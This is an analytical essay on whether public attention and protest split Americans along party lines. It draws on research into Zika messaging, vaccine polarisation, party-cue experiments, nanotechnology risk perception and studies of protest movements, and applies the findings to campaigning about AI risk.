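Early in 2016, Americans' views of Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects, had little to do with their politics. But climate campaigners had begun warning that warming would help the mosquitoes spread, and opponents of immigration had begun warning that migrants would bring the virus. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, tested how linking Zika to climate change or immigration affected people's concern about the virus.

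In one experiment, 2,400 American adults each read one of three randomly assigned news stories, all with the same accurate health information. One story was only about public health. Another opened with an environmental group's warning that global warming could spread Zika, and the third opened with an anti-immigration group's warning that illegal immigrants could spread it.

A questionnaire sorted participants by their values. The two groups that mattered most were the table's "egalitarians", who favour equality and collective action and tend to worry about climate change, and "traditionalists", who favour traditional authority and individual freedom and tend to worry about immigration. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread.

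| Story | Who worried more about Zika | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Public health only | Egalitarians | 0.45 |
| Linked to global warming | Egalitarians | 0.75 |
| Linked to illegal immigration | Traditionalists | about 0.2 |

Compared with the plain health story, the global warming story widened the gap between egalitarians and traditionalists by making traditionalists less worried. It did not make egalitarians more worried. The immigration story raised traditionalists' concern by roughly as much as it lowered egalitarians'.

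Being good at science did not stop people from judging facts by their group's values. Participants in one study judged the false claim that Europe was having a Zika outbreak. Among those a little above average in science comprehension, belief in the claim was 27 points higher when fear of Zika suited their group's values than when it didn't. Among people of average comprehension, the difference was about four points, which could be chance. Similarly, the parties are further apart on climate change among graduates than among non-graduates.

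This was one article about an unfamiliar disease, and it did not change support for government action against Zika. That support was already high in all three groups, so it had little room to change. The results also did not appear when Kahan and colleagues grouped people by left-right politics instead of by values. The experiment shows that linking a new danger to a divisive subject can change how people feel about the danger, but it doesn't show that this splits the parties.

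Insulting vaccine doubters may have a similar effect. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, found signs of division among people who read a message calling doubters "anti-science". Such messages usually group vaccine doubters with people who reject evolution or climate change.

AI campaigners also link their cause to other political issues. The October 2026 walkout, for example, partnered with the climate group Sunrise Movement. This is a much weaker link than a headline blaming global warming for Zika, but the Zika results are a reason to suspect it could still make AI risk more partisan.

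### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines, unlike those for HPV and hepatitis B, arrived in the middle of an existing party fight over the pandemic. Fowler and colleagues found that by July 2020 they could no longer separate partisan conflict from other kinds of controversy in public discussion of COVID-19. In polls from that summer, Republicans were already less willing than Democrats to take a vaccine, though none was available until December.

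It is harder to say whether leaders or voters turned against the vaccines first. Donald Trump's administration paid for much of their development and Trump took credit for them, so Republicans who were just following their president should have been keen. Morning Consult (2025) notes that many in right-wing circles criticised the vaccines once Joe Biden's administration was distributing them in 2021. That looks like a reaction against the other party, but Republican reluctance had begun while Trump was still in office.

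Gallup's explanation, quoted by TechTarget, is that Democratic officials and voters tended to follow medical authorities on COVID-19, while Republican officials and voters often doubted them. This doesn't show whether leaders or voters took these positions first. By August 2021, some Republican voters were clearly not following Trump on the vaccines, because part of the crowd booed when he recommended them at a rally in Alabama.

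Mandates cannot have started the split. Biden announced a vaccination rule for large employers in September 2021, more than a year after the party difference first appeared in polls. The rule may have hardened existing opinions.

### The spread to childhood vaccines

In 2013 Kahan described critics of childhood vaccines as a small group whose hostility most Americans did not share. He warned journalists that treating vaccination as another partisan issue, like climate change, might make it one. The parties have since moved far apart on the issue.

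Gallup has the longest polling series. In 2001, 66% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans said it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children. By 2019 the figures were 67% and 52%, so Republican support had started to slip before the pandemic. *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (Walker, 2026) puts the Republican figure at 27% in October 2026. Walker describes this as the share answering "extremely" or "very" important, but it is almost certainly "extremely" alone. In the same poll, 72% of all adults chose one of those two answers, which would be nearly impossible if only 27% of Republicans had.

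The Republican figure fell ten points between 2001 and 2019, while the Democratic figure barely changed. By 2026 the Republican figure had fallen another 25 points. This is a backlash, though it may have stopped getting worse, since the overall figure of 72% was up from 69% in 2024, but still below the 94% of 2001.

Other recent polls show how much the gap between the parties depends on the vaccine and the question. The figures below come, in order, from a Harvard and de Beaumont Foundation survey that Rodriguez (2025) reported, a Pew survey described in Bloomberg Government's *Republican Support for Key Childhood Vaccines Is Backsliding* (2025), three questions from the health research organisation KFF, and the Gallup poll that Walker covered.

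| Date | View | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Schools should require childhood vaccines | 90% | 68% | 22 points |
| October 2025 | Benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweigh its risks | 92% | 78% | 14 points |
| January 2026 | Confident that the hepatitis B vaccine is safe | 85% | 61% | 24 points |
| January 2026 | Confident that flu vaccines are safe | 82% | 52% | 30 points |
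| January 2026 | Confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe | 79% | 28% | 51 points |
| October 2026 | Vaccines are not more dangerous than the diseases they prevent | 93% | 61% | 32 points |

Most Republicans still support the older vaccines. The share who thought the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweighed the risks fell from 91% in 2016 to 78% in 2025. In November 2026, 30% of Republicans thought that children get too many vaccines, according to YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026).

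The hepatitis B figure fits Kahan's account least well, because hepatitis B was the account's example of a vaccine that stayed out of politics. The vaccine had been in routine use for more than thirty years when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary and replaced the members of the CDC's vaccine committee. KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025) reports that on December 5, 2025, the new members voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the shot for newborns whose mothers test negative. The Annenberg center had found party differences over the shot before the vote, so the vote did not create them. They may have come from Kennedy's earlier criticism or from the wider loss of trust after COVID-19.

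Whatever the cause, the disease and the way it spreads had not changed, which fits Kahan's view that nothing about a risk makes division inevitable. But the quiet introduction did not protect the vaccine permanently. People who want to keep AI risk out of party politics by keeping it away from public attention may face the same problem, since a politician can still raise the subject later.

### What AI has in common with vaccines

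Most people learn about AI risk from the news, as they did about the HPV vaccine, and in both cases campaigners have wanted laws. In Texas, the discovery that Merck had paid for lobbying on the vaccine helped to end that lobbying. AI safety campaigns are similarly accused of having hidden funders.

Kahan's preferred approach is mostly unavailable for AI policy. Health officials could add a vaccine to a list without a public vote, and pediatricians could explain it to parents one at a time. An agency might similarly set technical standards for testing AI systems, but a treaty to pause development would have to go through elected politicians, and people wouldn't hear about it from their family doctors.

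Vaccine mandates also apply to ordinary people, while a law on AI companies would not. Parents have to let someone inject their child, and may have to keep the child out of school if they refuse. Some of the opposition is to being forced. In a September 2025 poll for Senate Republicans, described in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), 50% of Republicans at least somewhat supported Florida's plan to end all vaccine mandates, and 60% agreed that the benefits of childhood vaccines far outweigh any risks, so at least 10% held both views. A pause on training large AI models would bind a few companies, so voters would have less reason to resent it as an order to them. That is a reason to expect less resistance than vaccines met, though Republicans who dislike regulation of business could still object.

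The vaccine cases are least helpful on protest itself, because organised protest came mainly from people who opposed vaccines or objected to being told to take them. None of the cases shows what happens when people march in support of an expert warning and ask the government to act on it. In some ways AI protesters are closer to the opponents of vaccines, because both tell the public that powerful companies are selling something dangerous. The two groups differ greatly in how much evidence they have, but a voter who distrusts large companies may find both appealing.

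Opposition to vaccines became much more closely tied to one party, and its activists gained a great deal of power as a result. One of the best known now runs federal health policy, but this has not made the public trust that policy. After the government cut the list of recommended childhood vaccines in January 2026, KFF (2026) found that 55% of Democrats trusted the CDC for information about vaccines, down nine points from a few months earlier. Among Republicans, whose party ran the agency, 43% did.

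## Does attention divide the public by itself, or only when parties take sides?

Public attention and party conflict usually start at the same time. Climate change became prominent while politicians were fighting over treaties and bills, and many parents first heard of the HPV vaccine from news about a fight over mandates. We can't tell from such cases what would happen if AI risk became prominent while leaders of both parties still agreed about it. But political scientists have a model that treats attention and party cues separately, and several experiments have varied only the cues.

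### Receiving a message and accepting it

The best-known model comes from the political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In this model, a message changes people's opinions only if they receive it (come across it and understand it) and then accept it.

According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary, the more engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. They resist messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. A message they accept becomes one more consideration in memory. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people answer a pollster by averaging the considerations that come to mind most easily at that moment, rather than by recalling a settled opinion.

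Party cues matter because they help people notice a conflict. Someone who hears that a new chemical is dangerous may not know whether that is a left-wing or right-wing claim, but they will know immediately if the warning comes from a senator they can't stand.

According to Zaller, when leaders of both parties agree, voters have no cue to resist, so the people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to adopt the shared position, whichever party they support. When leaders split, the closest followers of politics move apart, while people who ignore politics hardly change their views.

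American opinion on the Vietnam War went through both stages. In 1964 Congress authorised military force with only two senators voting against, and leaders of both parties supported the war. Opposition then began to appear. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller's reassessment of his earlier book, reports that between 1964 and 1966 moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while the best-informed turned against it. Zaller argues that the pro-war message was loud enough to reach both groups, but only the most attentive had heard the new antiwar message. It is hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions if liberals had simply been reasoning from their values.

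The federal budget deficit is a more recent example. In December 2007, under President Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. In December 2011, under President Obama, the reverse was true. Both times, the gap was widest among the best-informed voters. The deficit had grown in between, which might explain rising concern in both parties but not why Republicans became more concerned than Democrats.

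Cues can also link opinions that have no obvious connection. Zaller found that among well-informed voters in a 2008 survey, 63% of those who wanted to leave Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. Voters who followed the news could learn both positions from the same politicians.

### How attention multiplies a difference

The table applies the model to a made-up warning about AI. Suppose nobody is worried at first, supporters of both parties are equally likely to receive the warning, and everyone who accepts it becomes worried. In the first two rows, a Democratic senator gives the warning, and 50% of the Democrats who receive it accept it, compared with 10% of the Republicans. In the last two rows, leaders of both parties give the warning together, and 30% of those who receive it in each party accept it.

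| Share who receive the warning | Democrats who accept it | Republicans who accept it | Democrats now worried | Republicans now worried | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| 20% | 30% | 30% | 6% | 6% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30% | 30% | 24% | 24% | 0 points |

The gap between the parties equals the share of people who receive the warning multiplied by the difference between the two parties' acceptance rates. Quadrupling attention therefore quadruples the gap, unless the acceptance rates are equal, in which case the gap is zero at any level of attention. On this account, attention divides the public only when the two parties already respond differently, usually because of party cues.

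So a small gap in the polls is weak evidence of agreement while an issue is obscure. In the first row the gap is only 8 points, but Democrats are already five times as likely as Republicans to accept the warning. The near-equal concern about AI in 2025 could likewise have hidden a difference that more attention would expose. Pollsters could check by measuring the gap among people who already follow AI closely.

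In the example, the gap between the parties widens, but there is no backlash. The share of Republicans who are worried rises from 2% to 8% as attention grows, because rejecting a message doesn't change a person's opinion. Republican concern would fall only if Republicans accepted an opposing message from their own side or reacted against the Democratic one. Merkley and Stecula argue that they reacted against the Democratic message on climate change.

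A gap can also open when both parties' supporters are equally likely to accept the warning, if one side hears more of the news. Suppose 30% of each side would accept the warning, but it reaches 80% of Democrats and only 40% of Republicans. Then 24% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans become worried, a gap of 12 points. In this case, more attention would close the gap as the news reached the remaining Republicans.

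The weakest part of this arithmetic is its assumption that acceptance rates stay fixed as attention grows. Politicians can ignore an obscure issue, but once voters start asking about it they have to take positions, which may well differ. Attention could then create the cues that it multiplies. The arithmetic gives no estimate of how likely that is.

### Where party cues come from

In his 1992 book, Zaller wrote that experts develop new ideas and party leaders pass them on to the public. Twenty years later, he had abandoned that part of his account and thought that activists and interest groups were mainly responsible for getting a party to take up a new issue.

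Feminists gained influence in the Democratic Party despite resistance from union leaders and some civil rights leaders, and from 1976 onward they could ensure that its presidential candidates supported abortion rights. In the 1960s, the Republican Party had little interest in restricting abortion. Religious conservatives changed that by becoming active in its presidential nominations in the 1980s and congressional nominations in the 1990s. Once the parties clearly differed on abortion, well-informed voters who didn't care much about the issue tended to adopt their party's position.

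This history partly supports the worry about protest, since activists did cause the parties to take sides. But they did it over many years, by working inside the parties and influencing who became a candidate. A movement that marches past the offices of AI companies and has no influence over nominations has much less power to commit a party to a side. A campaign group that spent heavily in one party's primaries would be a closer parallel.

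Abortion is also an issue on which many voters would not follow their party. In surveys that returned to the same people after fifteen years, opinions on abortion were almost as stable as party loyalty. The correlation between people's earlier and later answers was 0.59 for abortion and 0.63 for party, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Some people who cared about abortion changed their party and kept their opinion. Over the same years, the correlation between party and abortion views rose from 0.07 to 0.22, and among the best informed from 0.04 to 0.36. A partisan gap can therefore widen without anyone changing their mind about the issue, if people move to the party that already agrees with them.

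Leaders often choose positions by guessing what voters will want at the next election. In 1963, President Kennedy privately believed that the United States could not hold Vietnam, but also that voters would not re-elect a president who gave it up. Polls at the time showed no deep public commitment to Vietnam. Zaller thinks politicians follow expected opinion more often than his book allowed, so their cues influence voters less than it claimed. A Republican leader who expects most Republican voters to fear AI has a reason not to mock the subject.

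Zaller also points to research by Gabriel Lenz, who found that voters readily adopt their candidate's position on an issue but then give it little weight when they vote. A wide partisan gap in a survey may partly reflect which answer people think their side gives. The gap would then be less of a threat to legislation than it looks, though lawmakers can't easily tell that from the poll.

### Experiments with parallel worlds

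If voters learn their party's position from other people, that position might depend on who happened to speak first. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested this in two online experiments with 4,581 Democrats and Republicans. In each experiment, they randomly divided participants into ten groups, called worlds, whose members didn't know the other worlds existed. Participants agreed or disagreed with up to 20 statements on subjects such as robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies, which the researchers had picked because few people had an opinion about them.

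In two of the worlds, people answered without learning what anyone else thought. In the other eight, people saw which party's supporters had been more likely to agree with the statement so far in that world, and the statement appeared in blue or red to match. Each answer updated this information for the next person. No politician or expert took a position, so the first few people to answer created the party cue for everyone after them.

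In the first experiment, the parties did not differ significantly on any of the 20 statements in the two worlds without cues. Among people with a strong party identity, the average gap between the parties was 29 points in the worlds with cues and 10 points in those without. Among the rest, it was 21 points with cues and 8 without.

Which side each party took was close to random. For 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more supportive party in some worlds and Republicans were in others. Between any two of the eight worlds, the parties switched sides on a given statement 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The answers of the first ten people had a correlation of 0.67 with the party gap among everyone who came later, compared with only 0.18 for opinions in the worlds without cues.

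The second experiment was a game in which participants competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with a statement. Before giving their own opinion, they had to choose an explanation for the parties' positions. Large divisions still appeared, but the first ten people mattered less. The correlation between their answers and later answers fell to 0.42, compared with 0.69 for opinions formed without cues. Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks turned people's attention from the crowd to the statement.

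The two worlds without cues are the closest test of whether attention alone divides people. Everyone in them had to think about 20 new political subjects, and opinions did not split along party lines. But the researchers had looked for statements with little appeal to either party, which partly explains the result. A warning about AI that comes with a demand for regulation is unlikely to be as neutral.

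The result about early supporters is more worrying for campaigners. If the first people the public associates with AI risk happen to be mostly Democrats, that alone may lead later Democrats to join and later Republicans to stay away. Once support for a statement leaned toward one party, reversing that would have taken an unlikely run of people breaking with their own side.

The experiments probably make this effect look stronger than it would be in politics. Participants saw a party label on nearly every statement, and the question itself began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican", whereas a march seldom comes with a party label. Party leaders can also override an early pattern. Macy and colleagues mention that Republican voters abruptly changed their minds in 1971, when President Nixon introduced wage and price controls.

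On the other hand, the participants could not argue with one another, and they saw no news coverage, advertising or organised campaigns, all of which might have reinforced the divisions. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more. But the experiments used topics that almost nobody had considered, so they resemble AI risk in 2023 more than AI risk after the 2026 midterms, when many of the first movers have already taken positions.

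### Division without any party cue

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, let researchers study a real technology with uncertain dangers before most people had heard of it. In December 2006, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed 1,862 American adults. About 1,500 of them read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about possible benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments for disease, and another about possible risks, such as harm from inhaling tiny particles. Neither paragraph mentioned a party or quoted anyone.

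People still divided, along the same values as in the Zika experiment. Traditionalists became more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks, and egalitarians became more likely to think the opposite. Earlier surveys had found that the few people familiar with nanotechnology mostly liked it, and some researchers inferred that the rest of the public would come to like it too. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), reports no support for that idea. People who already liked new technology were apparently more likely to have read about nanotechnology.

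This result counts against the simple view that attention only multiplies the cues politicians send. In the worked example's terms, the two acceptance rates differed before anyone had taken sides. The result is still consistent with Zaller's model, because people resist what conflicts with their leanings, and a warning about a new technology may remind them of old arguments over nuclear power. But it suggests that the public could divide even if politicians stayed silent.

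But a division over values is not necessarily a division between parties. In the summer of 2007 the same group ran a second study, *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008). About 400 people read only a definition of nanotechnology, and about 400 others read the definition, an argument for suspending its development and an argument for continuing it. The table gives their average concern on a six-point scale, where higher numbers mean more concern. "Individualists" put more weight on individual claims, and "communitarians" put more weight on collective ones.

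| Group | Definition only | With both arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Communitarians | 3.63 | 3.76 |
| Individualists | 3.66 | 3.57 |
| Democrats | 3.60 | 3.69 |
| Republicans | 3.67 | 3.64 |

The arguments opened a gap of 0.19 points between communitarians and individualists, who had been almost level. The gap between the parties changed direction but didn't grow. Without the arguments, Republicans were 0.07 points more concerned than Democrats, and with the arguments, Democrats were 0.05 points more concerned than Republicans. The evidence on ideology is mixed. The difference between liberals and conservatives stayed the same, but the Nanotechnology Project, which supported the research, reported that the two groups had moved apart in the first study.

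Another 800 people read the same two arguments, each attributed to an invented university expert. A photograph and a list of book titles, such as *The War on American Manhood* or *People Before Profit!*, hinted at each expert's values. When the expert who seemed egalitarian wanted to suspend nanotechnology and the one who seemed traditional wanted to continue it, the gap between egalitarian and traditional participants grew. When the experts swapped arguments, the gap reversed, and egalitarians viewed nanotechnology more favourably than traditional participants did. When participants were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side, the gap almost disappeared.

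Braman and colleagues conclude that people's trust in experts who share their values outweighs their first reaction to the arguments. That fits the Zika experiment, in which linking the virus to global warming or to immigration changed which group worried more about it. Information can start a modest division by itself, but who appears to be on each side can widen, cancel or reverse it. The experts in Braman and colleagues' study had recognisable values but no party, so the effect doesn't depend on politicians.

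John Gastil, one of the researchers, expected that once nanotechnology became better known, it would divide the public as nuclear power and climate change had. It never became a major public controversy in the United States, so his prediction was never tested.

### Do party cues weaken when an issue is prominent?

Attention may protect an issue from partisan division, because people have had more chance to learn about a prominent issue and may rely less on party cues. Ciuk and Yost (2016) found that party cues mattered less on prominent issues than on obscure ones. Earlier experiments described in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* also suggest that cues have limits. In one, cues had little effect on attitudes to abortion. In another, the details of a policy mattered more than its party label when people read a long description of it.

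But Ciuk and Yost decided for themselves which issues counted as prominent, and prominent issues differ from obscure ones in many other ways. People have usually held their opinion on abortion for decades, so a new party cue does little to change it. They might follow party cues on an issue that became prominent within a year or two as readily as on an obscure one.

In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) asked 978 Americans before the November 2018 election to rate how important 20 issues were to them. After the election, the same people gave their opinions on policies in those areas. For a random selection of the questions, the researchers told them that President Trump held either a liberal or a conservative position. Both were plausible because Trump had often expressed both.

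A liberal cue from Trump moved Republicans toward the liberal position, but it had less effect on those who cared about the issue. On a scale from -1 for opposing the liberal policy to 1 for supporting it, the shift was 0.32 among Republicans who did not care at all and 0.22 among those who cared very much. A conservative cue moved those who did not care by only 0.06 toward the conservative position, which could be chance, and those who cared very much by 0.18. The margins of error overlap, so these sizes are rough, but caring about an issue seems to make people harder to lead away from their party's usual position and easier to lead further toward it.

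Barber and Pope also looked at how much the public as a whole cared about each issue, which is closer to salience, and found that this made no difference to the strength of party cues. With only 20 issues to compare, they could easily have missed a small effect, but their result doesn't support the hope that prominence by itself weakens party cues.

If a Republican president called for leaving AI companies alone, Republicans' response would depend largely on what they regard as their party's usual position. If they regard it as opposition to regulating business, the president would have the most influence on those who cared most about AI. If they regard it as suspicion of powerful technology companies, that group would resist the president more. In 2026, prominent conservatives took both positions.

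An issue's prominence offers even less protection against partisanship after the parties have divided. *Reality Bites* (2015) reports a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Arguments and party cues all pushed voters toward their own party's existing position, whichever side the message supported. On such an issue, a good argument for the other side may only remind people of their own party's position.

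Party cues may be weaker outside experiments than most of this research suggests. Researchers often give people a bare party label and ask for an opinion seconds later. Rasmus Skytte studied the cues in real news reports, which barely changed most people's views on policy, according to Poliscidata's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*. Small effects could still add up over years of coverage, which a short experiment can't measure.

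How far apart the party leaders are may matter more than how prominent the issue is. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave people stronger or weaker arguments about oil drilling and about the DREAM Act, a proposed law to help immigrants who came to the country illegally as children. They told some participants that the parties were far apart and others that they were close together. According to a summary in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), which Druckman co-wrote, people moved toward their party's side only when they thought the parties were far apart, and they then also rated the arguments for that side as stronger. A weak argument with the party's support could then beat a strong one without it. People who thought the parties were close together went with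 the stronger argument.

Good arguments about AI risk would therefore persuade more people before party leaders take opposing sides than after. This gives campaigners a reason to seek attention early, as long as the campaign itself doesn't cause that split.

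## Do protests push supporters of different parties apart?

Protests have known dates and places, and some polls interview people every day, so researchers can check whether opinion changes when a protest begins. They mostly use two methods. An event study compares people interviewed shortly before a protest with people interviewed shortly after, and assumes that nothing else changed opinion in between. A local comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, checks whether opinion changed more in places that had a protest than in places that didn't, so that the effect of national news that reached both cancels out.

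Event studies and local comparisons can both mislead. An event study can't separate the effect of a protest from the effect of whatever provoked it. A local comparison misses the effect on people who saw the protest on television, because those viewers live everywhere. Either method can find no change on average while Democrats and Republicans move in opposite directions. Only separate results for each party would show that, and few researchers report them.

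### Fourteen American movements

The broadest evidence on recent American protest comes from Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*. They identified 14 waves, each a large and sudden rise in protest on one subject, in a database of about 110,000 protests held between January 2017 and May 2022. They compared the dates and places of these protests with tweets, Google searches and three large surveys. One survey, Nationscape, interviewed roughly 1,000 adults a day from July 2019 to January 2021.

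The table shows six of the movements. The crowd figures are minimums, because more than half of the records give no crowd size.

| Movement | Began | People counted in the first two weeks | Change in views on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's March | January 2017 | 4.2 million | No clear change |
| March for Science | April 2017 | 797,000 | No clear change |
| March for Our Lives (gun control) | March 2018 | 3.2 million | No clear change |
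| Climate Strike | September 2019 | 430,000 | No clear change |
| Protests against war with Iran | January 2020 | 12,000 | No clear change |
| George Floyd protests | May 2020 | 2.0 million | About 4 points more liberal |

Only the George Floyd protests coincided with a clear change in opinion, and their size doesn't explain why. The first Women's March drew twice as many people, and the March for Our Lives had about as many separate events.

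The Floyd protests began after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man. Nationally, the share of people giving liberal answers about race rose by about four points, and the share who would consider voting for Donald Trump fell by two or three. In one of the surveys, views on race moved slightly further in counties with protests than in those without. But that difference disappeared once Gethin and Pons allowed for each county's past vote, racial make-up and education. The killing, or the coverage of it, may have changed more minds than the marches did.

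Gethin and Pons combined all the movements and, using local comparisons, ruled out a change in policy views of more than one percentage point in either direction.

Protests attracted attention, but only briefly. Tweets and searches about a movement's subject jumped on the first day and returned to normal within about two weeks. The share of people who named the subject among the country's three most important problems stayed higher for about three months. For the six movements that were planned in advance and did not respond to a particular event, the rise was only about a third as large and lasted one month. Most AI marches are also planned in advance, so this is evidence against the first claim in the worry, that protest makes AI risk more prominent.

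The study is much less informative about party division, because Gethin and Pons report results by movement, not by party. Suppose that after a march, Democratic support for a policy rises by five points and Republican support falls by five. If the parties are the same size, average support stays the same, so Gethin and Pons would find no effect even though the partisan gap had widened by ten points. Their local results do count against the idea that marches drive away many more supporters than they attract.

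One result may be a sign of a backlash. After the movements planned in advance, approval of President Trump rose by 0.02 on a four-point scale, and the share of people who intended to vote fell by 0.8 percentage points. But this pattern appeared after only some of the movements, and not in the local comparisons. One of those movements, the Women's March of January 2020, coincided with Trump's impeachment trial in the Senate, which could have rallied his supporters on its own.

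*The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024), a revised version of the study, adds election results and the behaviour of politicians. Gethin and Pons again find very little effect, except from the Floyd protests, which increased support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on race. They conclude that protests generally don't cause a political backlash unless they become violent. So a violent act by someone connected with AI protest is a more serious danger to the cause than another peaceful march.

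All 14 movements were liberal, so they can't show how people respond to a protest whose politics are unclear. They were also far larger than any march about AI. Even the Iran protests drew at least 12,000 people, while the AI marches of 2026 drew hundreds at most. If four million people marching did not measurably change opinion, a few hundred probably didn't directly change it either.

### The George Floyd protests

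An average rise of four points could mean that both parties moved or that only one did. Reny and Newman (2021), in *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, distinguished between these possibilities using 378,507 interviews from the Nationscape survey, conducted from July 2019 to September 2020. In a kind of event study, they fitted one trend to the answers before May 28, 2020, the day after protests had spread across the country, and another to the answers after it, then measured the jump between the two trends at that date.

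Americans' opinion of the police worsened by 0.28 points on a four-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their perception of discrimination against Black people rose by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. But Reny and Newman found that almost all of the change in views of the police came from strong Democrats and people who scored low on measures of racial prejudice. Conservatives' views either did not change or shifted slightly and briefly.

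So the partisan gap widened without a backlash among Republicans, and overall agreement with the protesters rose.

The change among strong Democrats shrank considerably over the following weeks, though several months later their opinion of the police was still lower than before Floyd's death. White Americans as a whole drifted back toward their earlier views. The change was more lasting among Black, Latino and Asian Americans.

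To test whether Floyd's killing would have changed opinion without the protests, Reny and Newman looked at 15 other police killings of unarmed Black people during the survey. None had led to national protest or much national news, and opinion of the police barely changed after any of them. This suggests that a killing alone is not enough to change opinion. It doesn't show that the protests caused the change after Floyd's death, because the video of his death was also unusually shocking and millions of people watched it.

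Following the news mattered much more than living near a protest. Opinion changed about as much in counties with no protests as in counties with more than two, but it did not change significantly among people who paid no attention to politics or used no news media. The change was larger and lasted longer among people who watched the liberal channel MSNBC but not the conservative channel Fox than among those who watched Fox but not MSNBC. This is close to what Zaller's model predicts. But people choose their own channels, so differences between the viewers, rather than the coverage, could explain the gap.

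The effect of AI protests may depend on whether the parties already disagree about AI. Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about race and the police in early 2020, and politicians on each side had been voicing that disagreement for years. Protest then drew enormous attention to it. That is a good reason to expect protest to widen an existing gap, but it is weaker evidence that protest would open one where both parties start out equally worried.

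### The March for Science

On April 22, 2017, scientists and their supporters marched in cities across the United States. The march is the closest case to researchers protesting about AI, because the marchers were asking the public to trust experts. *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists* (Motta, 2018) surveyed one group of people online three days before the march and again two days after it.

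After the march, liberals thought better of scientists and conservatives thought worse of them. The conservative reaction was a real backlash, unlike the response to the Floyd protests. But the march had little effect on either group's opinion of scientific research.

This evidence about trust is the most direct support for the worry about AI protest. Motta's study ended two days after the march, so it can't show whether the distrust later spread to scientists' warnings.

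The surveys were only five days apart, so little besides the march could have changed people's minds between them. Both surveys questioned the same people, so a change in who answered can't explain the result. But everyone in the study lived through the march, so there was no unexposed group to compare them with. Opinions formed during a weekend of heavy news coverage may also fade as quickly as the tweets and searches did.

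Gethin and Pons studied the same march and three other movements. Three years later, answers to policy questions in counties that had protests had moved by less than a point relative to those in other counties. The two findings could both be correct, because Gethin and Pons measured views on policy, not scientists, and combined liberals with conservatives. A march might divide people over scientists for a while without changing average support for environmental policy.

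The march also took place three months into Trump's first term, when his administration was proposing deep cuts to research budgets. Many people on both sides saw it as a protest against him, so conservatives may have been defending their president. A march on an AI company's offices gives them less reason to do that, unless the president has sided with the company.

### Climate protest in Germany and Britain

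European researchers have studied climate protests that were often much more disruptive than the American marches. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) used a German survey that interviews the same people repeatedly, and compared answers given in the days before a climate protest with answers given in the days after. In a sample of 24,535, concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after protests. The study found no statistically significant fall in any part of the population.

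That is evidence against a large backlash, but a small one could have gone undetected. If a group made up a tenth of the sample, a simple before-and-after comparison of its answers would have a margin of error of about four points, more than three times the average effect. Concern could also have risen faster in some groups than in others.

*Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) studied Last Generation, a German group known for blocking roads and covering public structures in orange paint. The group's protests are closer in size to those about AI, since half of the 2022 events with a recorded crowd had ten people or fewer. Streyczek compared people in cities with and without a protest, in the two weeks before and the two weeks after it.

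The study found no statistically significant effect of protests on support for the Green Party or worry about the environment. After a protest, the share of people who worried a lot about the climate was 3.2 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. Only 29 protests and 1,068 people in the affected cities met the study's criteria, so it can't rule out a sizeable gain or loss.

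Its most useful result is that support for the Greens rose among people in urban areas and fell among people in rural ones on the day before each protest, and the two groups then drifted back. The protests are unlikely to have caused this, because Last Generation usually did not announce them in advance. Streyczek suspects that environmental news both shifted opinion and prompted people to protest. Someone who knew only that urban and rural Germans moved apart in the week of a road blockade would probably have blamed the blockade.

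People can easily make the same mistake about AI protests and blame them for division that the news caused. Marches tend to follow events such as the release of a powerful model or a fight over a bill, which can divide people by themselves.

For *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (2024), Kenward and Brick surveyed a nationally representative sample of 832 people before, during and after the Extinction Rebellion protests that disrupted central London in April 2019. They also ran an experiment with 1,441 people to test how media reports affected opinion.

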